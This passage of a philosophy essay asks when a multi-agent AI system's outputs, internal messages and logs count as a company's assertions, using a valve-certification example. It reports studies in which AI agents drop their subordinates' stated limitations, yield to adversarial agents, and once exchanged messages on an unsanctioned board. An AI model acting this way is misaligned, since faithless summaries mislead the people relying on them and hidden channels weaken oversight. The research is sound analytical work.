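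Ludwig uses the same pattern of votes to explain sincerity. In his example, a chess club will meet in the library on Friday nights if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. Each condition gets a two-thirds majority, though no member accepts all three. The club can still sincerely announce that the library meets its criteria if its members are jointly committed to acting accordingly. Without that commitment, the club would still be making the announcement, but insincerely.

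Gilbert's account makes the members' earlier agreement decisive. If the club's members openly agreed to let the three votes settle where they meet, they are jointly committed to the conclusion, as Jane was after she told Tom to choose, even though each of them privately rejects it. The checking agents in the valve system made no such agreement. The manufacturer chose the rule, and the engineers programmed the orchestrator to count the votes.

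Letting the conditions decide isn't always right either. Pettigrew imagines a scientific community in which everyone believes the same theory for opposite reasons. Half the scientists think the theory is simpler than its rival but less explanatory, and that simplicity matters more. The other half think it is less simple but more explanatory, and that explanatory power matters more. No majority accepts either set of reasons, yet it seems natural to say that the community believes the theory. Pettigrew concludes that in many contexts statements about what a group believes are too ambiguous to be useful, and that people should stop making them in those contexts. The interface agent could follow his advice by telling the customer that two of the three checks supported each condition but no check supported all of them.

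### Can AI agents be jointly committed?

The checking agents in the valve system are not jointly committed to anything, but engineers could build a system that comes closer. Suppose the orchestrator posts a plan in a channel that every agent can read: "Each of us will judge all three conditions. The majority on each condition decides, and we will all treat the result as settled." Each checking agent replies "Agreed" in the same channel. From then on, an agent told to depart from the plan refuses unless the others consent. If B skips the cold test, A writes to B, "You agreed to judge the cold test."

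This design reproduces a lot of Gilbert's account. The replies look like open expressions of readiness, and the shared channel gives every agent the same evidence that the others have replied. Unreliable private messages would make this harder, because each acknowledgement might get lost and so need its own acknowledgement, without end. The agents' refusal to deviate matches Gilbert's rule that nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone. The agents needn't have dealt with each other before, since Gilbert allows joint commitments among people who don't know of each other as individuals. Once they have accepted the plan, the three votes could commit them to the answer "yes" as votes commit the chess club.

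A's message to B has the form of a rebuke, but Gilbert would ask whether A has the standing to rebuke anyone. A robber who says "Give me your money!" makes a demand without the standing to make it. On Gilbert's account, A has standing only if it co-authored the commitment, and here the orchestrator wrote the plan. An agent that would reply "Agreed" to any plan has hardly expressed readiness to commit to this one. Engineers could test for this by posting a plan with an obvious flaw, such as one that omits the cold test. An agent that objects and proposes a correction has a better claim to be a co-author than one that accepts the plan.

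A related objection is that AI agents follow instructions and don't make agreements. Pressure to agree doesn't by itself rule out an agreement, because Gilbert thinks the parties to an agreement have rights under it however it was made. An employee who agrees to a plan because her boss expects her to is still committed to it. The question is whether an agent that writes "Agreed" has agreed at all. *Augur Augurem Videns... Belief and Make-Believe in Social Life*, a commentary on Gilbert, holds that people can't jointly commit themselves without at least a naive idea of what they are doing. Language models can explain what an agreement is, so they may meet a weak version of that requirement, but anyone who denies that they have intentions will deny that they can make an agreement.

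Engineers can't get around this by writing "We are a team, and we intend to answer the customer together" into every agent's instructions. Gilbert and Meijers hold that people who merely have matching states of mind don't yet owe each other anything. For the philosopher John Searle, however, a "we-intention" exists entirely within an individual mind and could exist even if there were nobody else (Tsohatzidis, 2007, *Intentional Acts and Institutional Facts*), so on his view the right internal state in each agent might be enough.

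Another problem is that the agents often stop running once the task is finished. Agents that run only briefly can still be jointly committed, since Bob and Lily's commitment may last no longer than a dance. Nor does an agent necessarily violate the commitment by being switched off. Gilbert notes that someone who becomes unable to continue will usually just say so, without asking the others for permission. But a customer may come back a month later, when the three checking agents no longer exist and a new interface agent answers. NASA's promise survives a change of managers because the new managers join an organisation that already made the promise. For new agents to take over a commitment in this way, something has to connect them to the old team, and in the valve system the obvious candidate is the manufacturer.

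The shared channel might therefore make the agents behave much as jointly committed people do for the length of a task, but it doesn't establish that they owe each other anything. Leighton's distinction between responding to norms and owning them applies here too, because an agent can respond reliably to "You agreed" without treating the agreement as its own.

### A voice constructed by a procedure

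Pettit (2023) asks less of a group's members than Gilbert does. In *Five elements of group agency*, he says they must acquiesce, which means going along with the part the group requires of them and accepting that others play theirs. They must do this intentionally but need not do it voluntarily. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starvation still acquiesces in the company's procedures.

The members go along with a voice that speaks for the group. Pettit takes this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a company of merchants or a state could act as one by letting a single spokesperson determine its aims and its view of the world. Because the members are disposed to act on what the spokesperson says, her words settle what the group thinks rather than report what it already thinks.

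Majority voting can't provide this voice as well as a person could, although Hobbes believed it could. The discursive dilemma shows that members who follow a majority on every question may have to act on contradictory views. Related results show that a similar problem is liable to arise with almost any procedure that derives the group's view on each question from the members' views on that question. Pettit concludes that a group must construct its voice by combining the members' views and checking that the results are consistent as a whole.

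Pettit suggests a straw vote as the simplest method. In the valve system, the orchestrator would record the three majorities in favour, ask whether the valve is certified, and get three votes against. It would find that the four results can't all be true and send them back to the checking agents, which would have to reverse at least one. They might recheck the cold-test record and decide that B was right to reject it. The system would then answer no and could give a reason. If no member changes a vote, Pettit says, the group fails and might have to dissolve. A customer service system would need something more practical, such as the reply "We can't confirm that valve V is certified."

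Even without the straw vote, the valve system's answer partly fits Pettit's idea of a constructed voice, because it is consistent and doesn't follow the checking agents' majority view on certification. But Pettit also thinks that a constructed voice represents an innovative choice by the group about which of its conflicting views to give up. In the valve system, the manufacturer made that choice in advance when it decided that the conditions would settle the answer. If the checking agents reconsider their votes among themselves, they do more of the constructing, so it is more plausible that the voice is theirs.

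It is less clear whether the checking agents acquiesce. Pettit contrasts human groups with ant colonies and beehives, which pursue goals as single agents although their members behave more or less mechanically. He says people can be held responsible for what they contribute and can't be enlisted without their knowledge. To count as members, they must at least foresee that doing as they are told will contribute to what the group does. The checking agents fit neither description well. Unlike ants, they can give reasons for their judgements, but they may have no information that their reports will contribute to an answer for a customer. Engineers could supply that information, but it wouldn't make the agents responsible for what they contribute.

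The manufacturer's employees don't have this difficulty, because they can go along with a procedure that lets the system settle the company's position on certification even if most of them have never heard of valve V. The company then couldn't excuse a wrong answer by saying that the system had misreported its views, because on Pettit's account the procedure determines those views rather than reporting them. Ludwig's condition for sincerity would also clearly apply. If the system tells customers that valve V is certified while the warranty department rejects frost claims because the valve "was never certified for outdoor use", the employees aren't acting on what the company said.

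## Does the final answer speak for the system?

Even if the manufacturer's employees let the valve system decide the company's position, some particular text has to convey that position to the customer. The two strongest candidates are the writing agent's summary and the interface agent's message. Which one counts matters when the texts differ or when only one of them leaves the system. It has hardly mattered so far because the two agents have produced the same sentence.

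### Drafting and sending

If the interface agent crashes before sending the draft, nobody has told the customer anything. Suppose instead that the writing agent produces three versions: "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use", "Valve V is probably certified" and "We can't confirm this". If the interface agent picks one to send, it would be strange to say that the manufacturer asserted all three.

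The writing agent is in much the same position as a speechwriter. If a speechwriter drafts a promise to cut taxes and the president crosses it out, nobody has promised anything. Similarly, in the valve system the manufacturer has given the writing agent the authority only to draft, not to speak.

Lackey's account depends on this distinction more than most accounts do, because she doesn't require an audience. On her view, the unsent draft fails to count as an assertion because the writing agent lacks the authority to speak, not because nobody read it. If the manufacturer let the writing agent add entries to a public list of certified valves, a new entry could be the manufacturer's assertion before any customer opened the list.

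A text can also change before it reaches the user. Suppose the writing agent drafts, "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use, but we tested it only to −10 °C." The interface agent, which has instructions to keep its answers short, sends only "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use." If a newspaper left a line out of the manufacturer's press release, the manufacturer could say that the newspaper had misquoted it. But the interface agent is more like the manufacturer's own printer, since the manufacturer runs it and chose its instructions. If that printer left the line out of a safety leaflet, the manufacturer would have issued a leaflet without the warning.

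The final answer needn't keep any of the draft's wording. A customer who writes in Polish may get a translation that contains none of the writing agent's words, but the company has still told her that the valve is certified. Real systems have similar steps between writing and sending, such as the citation agent in Anthropic's Research feature.

These cases support treating the sent message as the system's answer. But some systems also release the writing agent's summary as a separate document, with a short covering message from the interface agent. The writing agent is then more than a speechwriter, because the customer receives its summary as the result of the work. Which of the two counts as "the answer" may depend partly on how the system's builders have labelled them.

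### How builders label the answer

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies delegate work to each other. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google published it in April 2025, version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support it. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* separates messages from artifacts. A client sends a message, and the agent opens a task and puts its results into one or more artifacts. Messages carry requests, clarifications and progress updates, but "SHOULD NOT be used to deliver task outputs". Google Cloud's *Artifact* similarly contrasts the product of a task with "point-to-point communication".

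Suppose a building firm's purchasing agent asks the valve system about valve V through A2A. The system should return "Checking the frost records now" as a message and "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use" as an artifact. One practical reason is that clients can't rely on messages for critical information, since agents don't have to store every message and a client that loses its connection may miss some.

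The separation isn't strict, because "should" marks a recommendation in the specification, and an agent may answer a simple request with a single message and no task. Ghumare warns programmers that their software must treat such a message as a complete answer. An agent can also send an artifact in pieces, with a flag on the last one. If the first piece is "Valve V is certified for outdoor use" and the next is "down to −10 °C", a client that acts on the first piece alone misses the temperature limit.

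A single model's output can also have labeled parts. OpenAI's guide to its harmony response format describes three "channels" for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. The model writes its reasoning to the analysis channel, most tool calls to the commentary channel, and text for the user to the final channel. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show users the raw reasoning, because it may be harmful or reveal instructions the developer wants to keep private.

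The channels also affect what the model sees on its next turn. After a final answer, developers should normally keep the answer and delete the reasoning that preceded it, unless that reasoning includes tool calls. The model's next reply therefore builds on what the user has seen. This fits Stalnaker's account of assertion quite well, since the final answer becomes part of what both parties can presuppose and the reasoning doesn't.

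*Designing Agentic AI Ecosystems and Experiences*, from the business software company SAP, includes a guideline to build a group of agents around one orchestrating agent, SAP's assistant Joule, which handles all contact with users. In SAP's research, most people preferred a single assistant, and many found interacting with several confusing and unnecessary. The guideline therefore limits how much users see of what the agents write to each other. It also places responsibility for outcomes on the system and not on the user, which in context seems to mean that users shouldn't have to work out which agent to ask. The guideline doesn't determine who must answer for a false statement.

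### Does a label confer authority?

The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that a model's reasoning and its final answer are the same kind of text, separated by markers. The model writes these markers itself. If a marker were enough to give an answer authority, the model could authorise itself to speak for a company by writing a few more tokens.

A label isn't enough to make something an assertion either. If someone at the manufacturer asks the system for a brochure headline, it might return "Valve V: made for any weather" as an artifact or in the final channel. That is the output of the task, but the system has only supplied a headline that the company may or may not use. The label also isn't necessary, because the system may answer in a direct message with no artifact. OpenAI's guide has a similar exception, in which the model sometimes writes a short preamble for the user in the commentary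 channel before calling its tools. If a preamble read "Valve V is certified, so I'll look up the price next", the customer would receive a claim about the valve outside the final channel.

Labels can still do more than route text. A company's press office might stamp statements "approved for release". The stamp itself gives no authority, so a thief who stole it couldn't speak for the company, but employees and journalists can use it to tell which statements are official. In Ludwig's terms, the stamp helps a text get its status because people accept the practice of using it. The final channel could work the same way if the manufacturer connected it to the customer's screen and customers understood that what appeared there was the manufacturer's answer. The authority would come from the manufacturer's decision to deploy the system for this purpose, and the label would show which texts the decision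 covered.

A2A can also identify who is behind an agent. Each agent publishes an "agent card", and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists fields for a provider and digital signatures. A valid signature can help a client check where the card came from, but it doesn't show that the provider stands behind every answer, just as a genuine employee badge doesn't show that its owner may speak for the company. The card also lists the agent's skills, which the specification treats as descriptions of what the agent is likely to do well. A listed skill such as "Answers certification questions" is evidence that the manufacturer wants the system to speak on that topic, though weaker evidence than an explicit statement. The protocol allows extensions, so someone could add a field for the topics on which a provider agrees to be held to its agent's answers.

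SAP's single interface helps with a different condition, Ludwig's requirement that the audience know who speaks for the principal. A customer who deals with only one agent has little trouble identifying it. But a poorly chosen name can mislead people about what they're dealing with. Almost all the participants in SAP's research associated "agent" with a human, and some expected an "HR agent" to be a member of the human resources team. A valve customer who reads "The certification agent has confirmed this" might similarly think that an employee had checked the records.

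### What happens to the subagents' findings

An answer can reach the customer through the right channel and still misrepresent what the subagents found. Xie and colleagues built a benchmark, RI-Bench, to measure how often this happens. "RI" stands for role integrity, which roughly means that an agent carries out its role's duties when it uses material from its subordinates. Their parliamentary committee experiment is one of the benchmark's three tests. Eight models played senior roles in a total of 12,392 runs. The subordinates' material was written in advance, so the researchers could change one feature of it without changing the case. Each model was tested with one prompt that gave only the role and the task, and with another that also listed the role's duties.

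In one test of fact-checking, the model played a judge in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted a false procedural fact, such as the wrong lower-court outcome, in one side's arguments, but the judge also had access to the correct record. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error as fact. That may be an overestimate, because in a sample of 15 such rulings, a majority of human annotators confirmed the error in only five. The models may also have remembered the cases from training.

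The result is less reassuring for the valve system because its writing agent receives one line from the orchestrator and has nothing to check it against, whereas the judge could open the correct record.

The models did worse at passing on limitations. Without a list of duties, the committee chairs dropped both of a witness's limitations in 47% of cited claims across all eight models, with a range of 20% to 65% between models. With the list, the overall rate fell to 33%, though Claude Opus 5 stayed at 20% and a small Qwen model at about 60%. In a typical run the model opened every file, so the models seem to have dropped the limitations mostly while writing, not because they hadn't looked at the evidence.

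The exact rates are uncertain because the three people who labelled a sample of the reports disagreed widely, judging that anywhere from 14% to 85% of the claims had lost both limitations. The comparisons between models and prompts are therefore more informative than any single percentage. The measure is also lenient in some ways. A chair passed if it kept one of the two limitations, and it didn't count as failing if it never mentioned the claim.

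The remaining test, on weighing arguments, had models play the chairs who decide whether a machine-learning conference accepts a paper. For each of 118 real submissions, three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it. The chairs followed the vague majority 48% of the time. When the prompt spelled out their duties, such as weighing evidence instead of counting votes, the rate fell to 28%.

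Only part of that 48% was deference to the majority. Models that saw only the paper disagreed with the conference 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 percentage points. This difference ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 47 points for GLM-5.3. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews changed little, so the models seem to have responded to the reviews' arguments. Listing the duties also lowered the chairs' agreement with the majority from 99% to 91% in cases where the majority wrote the detailed reviews and agreed with the conference.

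This test is especially relevant to the relation between writing and sending because it had two senior agents in sequence. An area chair wrote a recommendation, then a program chair read it with the paper and reviews and made the final decision. Without the list of duties, the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases. Xie and colleagues conclude that the second agent keeps the first one's tendency to follow the majority almost unchanged. But both agents read the same reviews, which could also have persuaded each of them separately. Either way, the second agent caught few of the first one's mistakes, and the valve system's interface agent has much less information than the program chair had.

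RI-Bench doesn't show that hierarchy causes these failures, because it has no comparison group of agents working without a hierarchy. The agents also couldn't ask their subordinates questions or request a revision, which an orchestrator in a real product often can. The software around a model may matter too. On a small set of hard committee cases, with the duties listed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept at least one limitation in 27% of the claims it cited when run in one program and 69% in another. A manufacturer chooses both the model and the software, so it has some control over how faithful the summaries are.

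### Pressure from other agents

The senior agents in RI-Bench faced a majority that was vague but not trying to deceive them. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, April 2026) tested a more hostile setting. A representative agent read the opinions of five other agents, then answered questions that each had one correct answer. The researchers had secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer.

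Most models withstood one or two such adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed once three of the five were adversaries. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10% when all five were. The representative also erred more often when its adversaries were more capable models, or when a single adversary wrote a longer argument. With no adversaries, the other agents' opinions left its accuracy unchanged or slightly improved it.

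Most of these models are small, and all are old by late 2026 standards, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to current products. But there is some evidence of the same pattern in newer models. In a smaller RI-Bench experiment with four models and 30 papers, the chairs followed a vague majority 28% of the time when it was two to one, 53% when it was three to one, and 62% when it was four to one. The valve system has three checking agents, so a lone dissenter would face a two-to-one majority. It might still do badly if it wrote one short sentence and the other two wrote several paragraphs each.

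An answer produced under such pressure can still be the team's answer. Human committees are sometimes swayed by whoever talks longest, and we still treat their reports as the committee's. Bad deliberation is a reason to distrust a claim, or to criticise whoever organised the discussion, but it doesn't show that the claim belongs to someone else.

### "Tested only to −10 °C"

Suppose all three checking agents report that valve V meets both conditions, but one adds, "Frost-tested only to −10 °C." The orchestrator passes this note on, the writing agent leaves it out, and the customer receives "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use." She installs the valve where winter nights reach −25 °C.

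The manufacturer's rule determines whether the answer is false. If the frost test only requires −10 °C, the valve is certified and the answer is true, though the omission may mislead her badly. If the test requires −20 °C, the valve hasn't passed and the answer is false. On Marsili's account, the manufacturer has asserted in both cases that the valve is certified. It hasn't asserted that the valve will survive −25 °C, because the message doesn't explicitly say so.

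Lackey would count dropping the limit as the act of a bad spokesperson, because the topic is within the system's authority and the only fault is carelessness. It is less clear which agent is the bad spokesperson. The writing agent carelessly left out the limit but only drafted the answer, and the interface agent, which speaks to the customer, never received the limit. Lackey allows several spokespersons to act for a group, so one could treat the two agents as acting together, or treat the interface agent as a spokesperson whom the writing agent briefed badly. The manufacturer has made the claim under either description.

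Marsili's account could lead to a different verdict, because he lets authority depend on more than topic. If the manufacturer has authorised the system to speak about certification only when it states every test limit, then the system had no authority to send the unqualified yes and was not a spokesperson for that statement. But an instruction such as "State every test limit" might only describe how to do the job well. If a company tells its press officer to be polite and she is rude, the company has still made the statement.

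The RI-Bench results are a reason to read most such instructions in this second way. Models given a list of their duties still dropped both limitations from about a third of the claims they cited. The list included distinguishing uncertainty from established findings, but not repeating every limitation. If every such duty were a limit on authority, a company could disown a large share of its system's answers. Customers wouldn't know which ones, because an answer that omits a limitation looks the same as one that had none to include. So a manufacturer that wants the instruction to limit the system's authority should at least tell its customers about it.

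On Ludwig's account, the system has spoken for the manufacturer if the valve meets the rule. If the test requires −20 °C, the system has spoken for the manufacturer only if the manufacturer let it settle certification questions by announcing the result. Hughes and Tollefsen require the group to intend the particular claim, so for them the system is not a spokesperson here, even if the summary is faithful.

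On Gilbert's account, the checking agents have no joint view for the writing agent to represent, because they never jointly committed themselves to anything. The employees might have such a commitment if they had openly agreed to let the system's answers stand as the company's position. If, as Pettit holds, a spokesperson's words settle what the group thinks, there is no earlier view for the summary to distort. His consistency check could also miss the omission, because "certified for outdoor use" and "tested only to −10 °C" may both be true.

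Most plausibly, a summary doesn't have to be faithful to count as the principal's claim. Otherwise a company could avoid making false claims by using a careless summariser. But if the system gives an attributed report, faithfulness affects whether the report is accurate. "Our frost checker found no problems with valve V" is a claim about what the checking agent found, so leaving out the limit can make the report false or misleading, even if the valve is certified.

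The table shows what each account implies about an unqualified yes, assuming that the manufacturer is the principal, that it has authorised the system to answer questions about certification, and that software can meet each account's conditions for being a spokesperson. "Draft" means text that never leaves the system, "released summary" means the writing agent's text when the customer receives it as a report, and "sent message" means what the interface agent writes to the customer.

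| Account | Draft | Released summary | Sent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflationary | No | Only if the writing agent counts as a suitable member | Only if the interface agent counts as a suitable member |
| Lackey | No, because the writer has authority only to draft | Yes, even if careless | Yes, even if careless |
| Marsili | No, because it commits nobody | Yes, but only what it explicitly says | Yes, but only what it explicitly says |
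| Hughes and Tollefsen | No | No, unless the company intended this claim | No, unless the company intended this claim |
| Ludwig | No, because it hasn't been presented to anyone | Yes, if the claim follows from the rule and the records or the system may settle the matter | Same as for the released summary |
| Gilbert | No | Only if the employees are jointly committed to accepting it | Only if the employees are jointly committed to accepting it |
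| Pettit | No, though it may record the company's view | Yes, if the employees go along with the procedure | Yes, if the employees go along with the procedure |

The entries for Gilbert and Pettit extend their accounts to what groups assert, though those accounts are mainly about what groups believe and how they act. Some verdicts would change if the interface agent claimed to speak for the agents themselves. On Ludwig's account, the interface agent could then speak sincerely only if the agent that reported the −10 °C limit were committed to working from a finding that omits the limit.

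## Are internal messages and logs assertions by the system?

The log keeps everything the agents wrote while producing the customer's answer. In the three-condition version of the valve system, each condition passes by two votes to one and the customer gets a yes, but Agent A's report to the orchestrator contains the sentence "The pressure test failed." If the valve bursts a year later, the customer's lawyer could obtain the log and argue that the system itself said the valve had failed the pressure test.

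His argument treats three questions as one: whether agent A asserted to the orchestrator that the test had failed, whether the system asserted it to anyone, and whether the note is evidence of what the system had found before it answered. The note can be such evidence even if neither agent A nor the system asserted that the test had failed, just as a gauge reading is evidence of the pressure in a pipe although the gauge asserts nothing.

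### What one agent tells another

If software can assert anything, agent A's note is a good candidate for an assertion. It presents a specific proposition as true, and the orchestrator could ask A how it knows.

The same words can appear elsewhere in the log without asserting that the valve failed its pressure test. Before opening the test record, A might write in its reasoning text, "Suppose the pressure test failed. Then the other two conditions don't matter." A software tool might record "Pressure test failed" because its own program crashed, which gives no information about the valve. If the agents can read each other's reports, B might write, "Agent A reports that the pressure test failed, but the record shows a pass." B is attributing the claim to A and disagreeing with it. The stored copy of A's note isn't a further assertion either, because it only preserves the original.

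A search for "pressure test failed" returns all of these lines. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how misleading counting such matches can be.

### Counting errors in a travel-planning team

Rodrigues studied a system in which three agents plan a trip. A planner writes the itinerary, a booking agent handles flights and hotels, and an advisor covers weather and restaurants. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination and told it to repeat that destination in every update. In some runs the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent broadcast its output to the other two. A language model compared each output with six facts, such as the destination, the airport and the dates, and flagged every fact that the output contradicted. It flagged 29% of the facts without messages and 55% with broadcasting. Rodrigues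 at first attributed the increase to contamination, meaning that the booking agent's error had spread to the other agents.

But a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has the destination right, and the judge would flag it anyway. Rodrigues therefore withdrew the contamination claim and had three models from different companies label 1,832 saved outputs again, fact by fact, with four possible labels. Applied to the valve system, and supposing that valve V really passed its pressure test, they would work like this:

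| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted wrong | The output gives a false value as its own view, or plans on it | "The pressure test failed." |
| Attributed | A false value appears only as someone else's claim, or as one side of an open conflict | "Agent A reports that the pressure test failed, but the record shows a pass." |
| Asserted correct | The output addresses the fact and every value it gives is right | "The valve passed its pressure test." |
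| Absent | The output doesn't address the fact | "The certificate is in date." |

Let H_A be the share of facts labelled "asserted wrong" and H_T the share labelled "attributed". A judge that flags every false value measures their sum, the mention rate H_M. So when someone compares two ways of running a team, the change in mentions also splits into two parts:

ΔH_M = ΔH_A + ΔH_T

Suppose three checking agents, A, B and C, work separately, and only A wrongly reports that a test failed. One of the three reports mentions the false result, so H_M and H_A for that result are both 1/3. If B and C then read A's report and dispute it in their own, all three reports mention the result and H_M rises to 1. H_A stays at 1/3 because only A asserts it.

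The travel system gave a very similar result. Broadcasting raised the mention rate by 0.1996. Attributed errors rose by 0.2204 and asserted errors fell by 0.0208, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in asserted errors ran from −0.0458 to +0.0041, so the data don't show that broadcasting changed them. The judges labelled 50 outputs from the planner and the advisor in the broadcast runs. By majority vote, they found that 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, one gave the right destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

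The increase in the mention rate was also close to the largest that quoting alone could produce. The planner and the advisor wrote five of every eight judged outputs, and the booking agent's error affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If the planner and the advisor had mentioned both false values in every output, the mention rate would have risen by 5/8 × 2/6, or about 0.208. Their attributed mentions raised it by 0.204. The booking agent asserted the wrong destination in 80% of its outputs when it could read its teammates' outputs, compared with 96% when it could not. In the other 20%, it reported the conflict.

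These figures come from one test system with 13 handwritten scenarios, and the main comparison includes only ten broadcast runs. Language models assigned all the labels and mostly agreed with each other, but no person has yet checked the labels; Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for that purpose. The agents also had instructions to point out discrepancies, which encourages attributed reports, but attributed errors still rose in later trials without those instructions. In a second task, planning a software project, broadcasting left the mention rate almost unchanged.

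The later runs gave mixed results on assertion. Rodrigues ran 40 new trials per condition and used two Claude models as judges. Asserted errors fell by about 0.05 when an error counted only if both judges called it asserted, and rose by about 0.016 when one judge was enough. When the agents ran on Meta's Llama model instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, 2 of 40 outputs from the planner and the advisor asserted the wrong destination. When they ran on the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, broadcasting cut asserted errors from about 16% to 2% of the facts by one judge's ratings, while mentions rose from 35% to 57%. The study therefore doesn't rule out that agents sometimes adopt each other's errors, but it provides stronger evidence that mentions are a poor guide to assertions.

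The label "asserted wrong" is also broader than assertion in the usual sense. It covers an itinerary that plans on the wrong city, and planning on something isn't the same as claiming it, so if anything the label probably overcounts what the agents asserted to each other.

A log with many false sentences may therefore contain few false assertions. In the original broadcast runs, the agents attributed 78% of the false values they mentioned to another source. A lawyer who finds "the pressure test failed" forty times in the valve system's log may have found one claim by agent A and 39 quotations of it. Rodrigues warns that a company that chose its agents by counting false sentences would favour agents that hide disagreement. In the valve system, an orchestrator that passed A's dissent to the writing agent would score worse than one that dropped it.

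### Addressee, authority and intention

Rodrigues's labels apply to what each agent asserts. Whether the system also asserts it depends partly on who the message is for, and accounts of group assertion disagree about how much the audience matters. Lackey doesn't require an audience, so on her account A's note isn't ruled out merely because no customer read it. Ludwig accepts that a person can assert something alone, for example in a secret diary, but he thinks we understand such cases by their similarity to ordinary communication. A group's spokesperson's job is to make the group's joint commitments known to others, and a message that stays among the agents doesn't do that. The diary comparison also fits one agent better than a company, since on Ludwig's view a group has no voice of its own.

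The clearer reason why A's note is not the manufacturer's claim is that the manufacturer authorized A only to report to the orchestrator. Similarly, if a laboratory technician emails her supervisor that a valve failed its pressure test, she has made a claim, but her employer has not. Lackey would say that she has no authority to speak for the company, and Marsili would say that her email commits her and not the company. An agent's reasoning text is even less plausibly the manufacturer's claim, because the manufacturer didn't authorize anyone to speak through it.

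The manufacturer could change this by making part of the log its official test register and giving the checking agents authority to enter results. A's entry "Pressure test: failed" could then be the manufacturer's assertion, like an entry on a public list of certified valves. A log entry can be an assertion if the company uses the log to make official statements.

A's report is intended to convey to the orchestrator what A found. A's reasoning is meant to work out an answer, and it can do that even if some of its sentences are false. For example, an agent might write "The pressure test failed" in its reasoning, reopen the record, notice that it had read the wrong row and report a pass. In Butlin and Viebahn's terms, the report has a descriptive function, and many lines of the reasoning may not have one. Those lines also fail Lackey's condition that the speaker reasonably intend to convey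 the claim, even if an agent can have intentions. On Hughes's and Tollefsen's accounts, neither text counts as an assertion, because the manufacturer doesn't intend to convey through either of them that the test failed.

A deflationist has more trouble with internal messages. Suppose all three checking agents had told the orchestrator that the pressure test failed. If they are the suitable members, the team seems to have asserted that the test failed, although no message left the team. A deflationist can avoid this result by counting only what suitable members assert to outsiders, but then the checking agents, which never address outsiders, can't assert anything for the team.

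Internal messages can also help a group form a view that it never announces. A company's board settles a policy when the directors vote, and the minutes record the result whether or not the company publishes it. On Gilbert's or Pettit's account, messages among agents might similarly settle what the team thinks, but A's note would be only one of those messages.

The number of internal messages doesn't change who is speaking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. Investigators can learn a great deal about the agents from those messages, but on an authority-based account they aren't statements by the whole group or by OpenAI, because no agent had been appointed to speak for either.

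Which messages count as internal depends on who runs each agent. Suppose agent A belongs to an independent testing laboratory and sends its report to the manufacturer's orchestrator through the A2A protocol. If the laboratory authorised A to report results to clients, "The pressure test failed" could be the laboratory's assertion to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's log would contain the same line if A were the manufacturer's own agent, so a reader would need to know who runs A to tell whether the message was internal.

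### Evidence about the system

The lawyer doesn't need to show that the system asserted anything. A's note is evidence that A judged the test to have failed. If the log shows that the report reached the orchestrator before the customer got her answer, the note is also evidence that the system had a warning when it said yes.

It is weaker evidence about the valve, and quoting it alone can be very misleading. On the earlier assumptions, with checking agents that are right 80% of the time, someone who reads only A's note should think it 80% likely that the valve failed the test. Someone who also reads that B and C judged that the valve passed should think failure only 20% likely. "The system found that the pressure test failed" is a poor description of this log, because only one agent found that and the orchestrator accepted the opposite.

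American evidence law makes a comparable distinction. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) contains the federal rules on hearsay, roughly statements made outside the trial and offered to prove that what they state is true. In its notes, the drafting committee explains that "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one." The rules generally exclude hearsay, but they don't count a statement as hearsay if the other side offers it against the party responsible for it. That party may be responsible for what its employee said about a matter within the scope of her job, even if it never authorised her to speak for it. Under an older test, courts asked whether making the statement was itself part of the job, which excluded most damaging statements because few employers hire people to make them.

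The committee also notes that a party's books and records can be used against it whether or not it meant to disclose them. So a court could use a technician's email against a company that had told the public nothing. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because the rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, and no person wrote A's note. If a court decided that the note was not a statement, the hearsay rule would not exclude it, and the court might treat it more like the printout of a gauge.

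A log may also record that A sent its report but not whether the orchestrator's model ever processed it. And the manufacturer may have stored the note without any employee reading it, so the note is better evidence of what information the system had than of what anyone at the company knew.

### When other people see the log

Suppose the manufacturer adds a panel beside the chat window where customers can watch the agents work. A customer reads "The pressure test failed" in A's report, and then the interface agent says that the valve is certified. Showing customers A's report doesn't by itself make "The pressure test failed" the manufacturer's claim. Similarly, a town council that broadcasts its meetings doesn't call a bridge unsafe just because viewers hear one councillor do so.

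How the manufacturer presents the panel can change this. Under the heading "Notes from our checking agents", the panel is an attributed report, and the manufacturer is answerable for whether the agents wrote those notes. Under the heading "Test results for valve V", the same lines look like results from the manufacturer. On Marsili's account it has probably asserted them, since it chose to present them as true under its own name. The case for assertion is also stronger if the panel shows a summary that another agent writes for the customer, such as "I found a failed pressure test and am checking it again", because the summary is meant to inform the customer and the raw log was not.

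Giving the log to an auditor can itself convey information. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the tax authorities had demanded papers that taxpayers' accountants had prepared. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that producing the papers implicitly admits that they exist and that the taxpayer has them. The Congressional Research Service's *A Sketch of Supreme Court Recognition of Fifth Amendment Protection* explains that producing them also indicates that the taxpayer believes they are the papers demanded. The Court held that these admissions were not the kind of testimony protected by the constitutional right against self-incrimination. But its analysis separates the act of producing a document from the truth of its contents, and the same distinction applies to logs.

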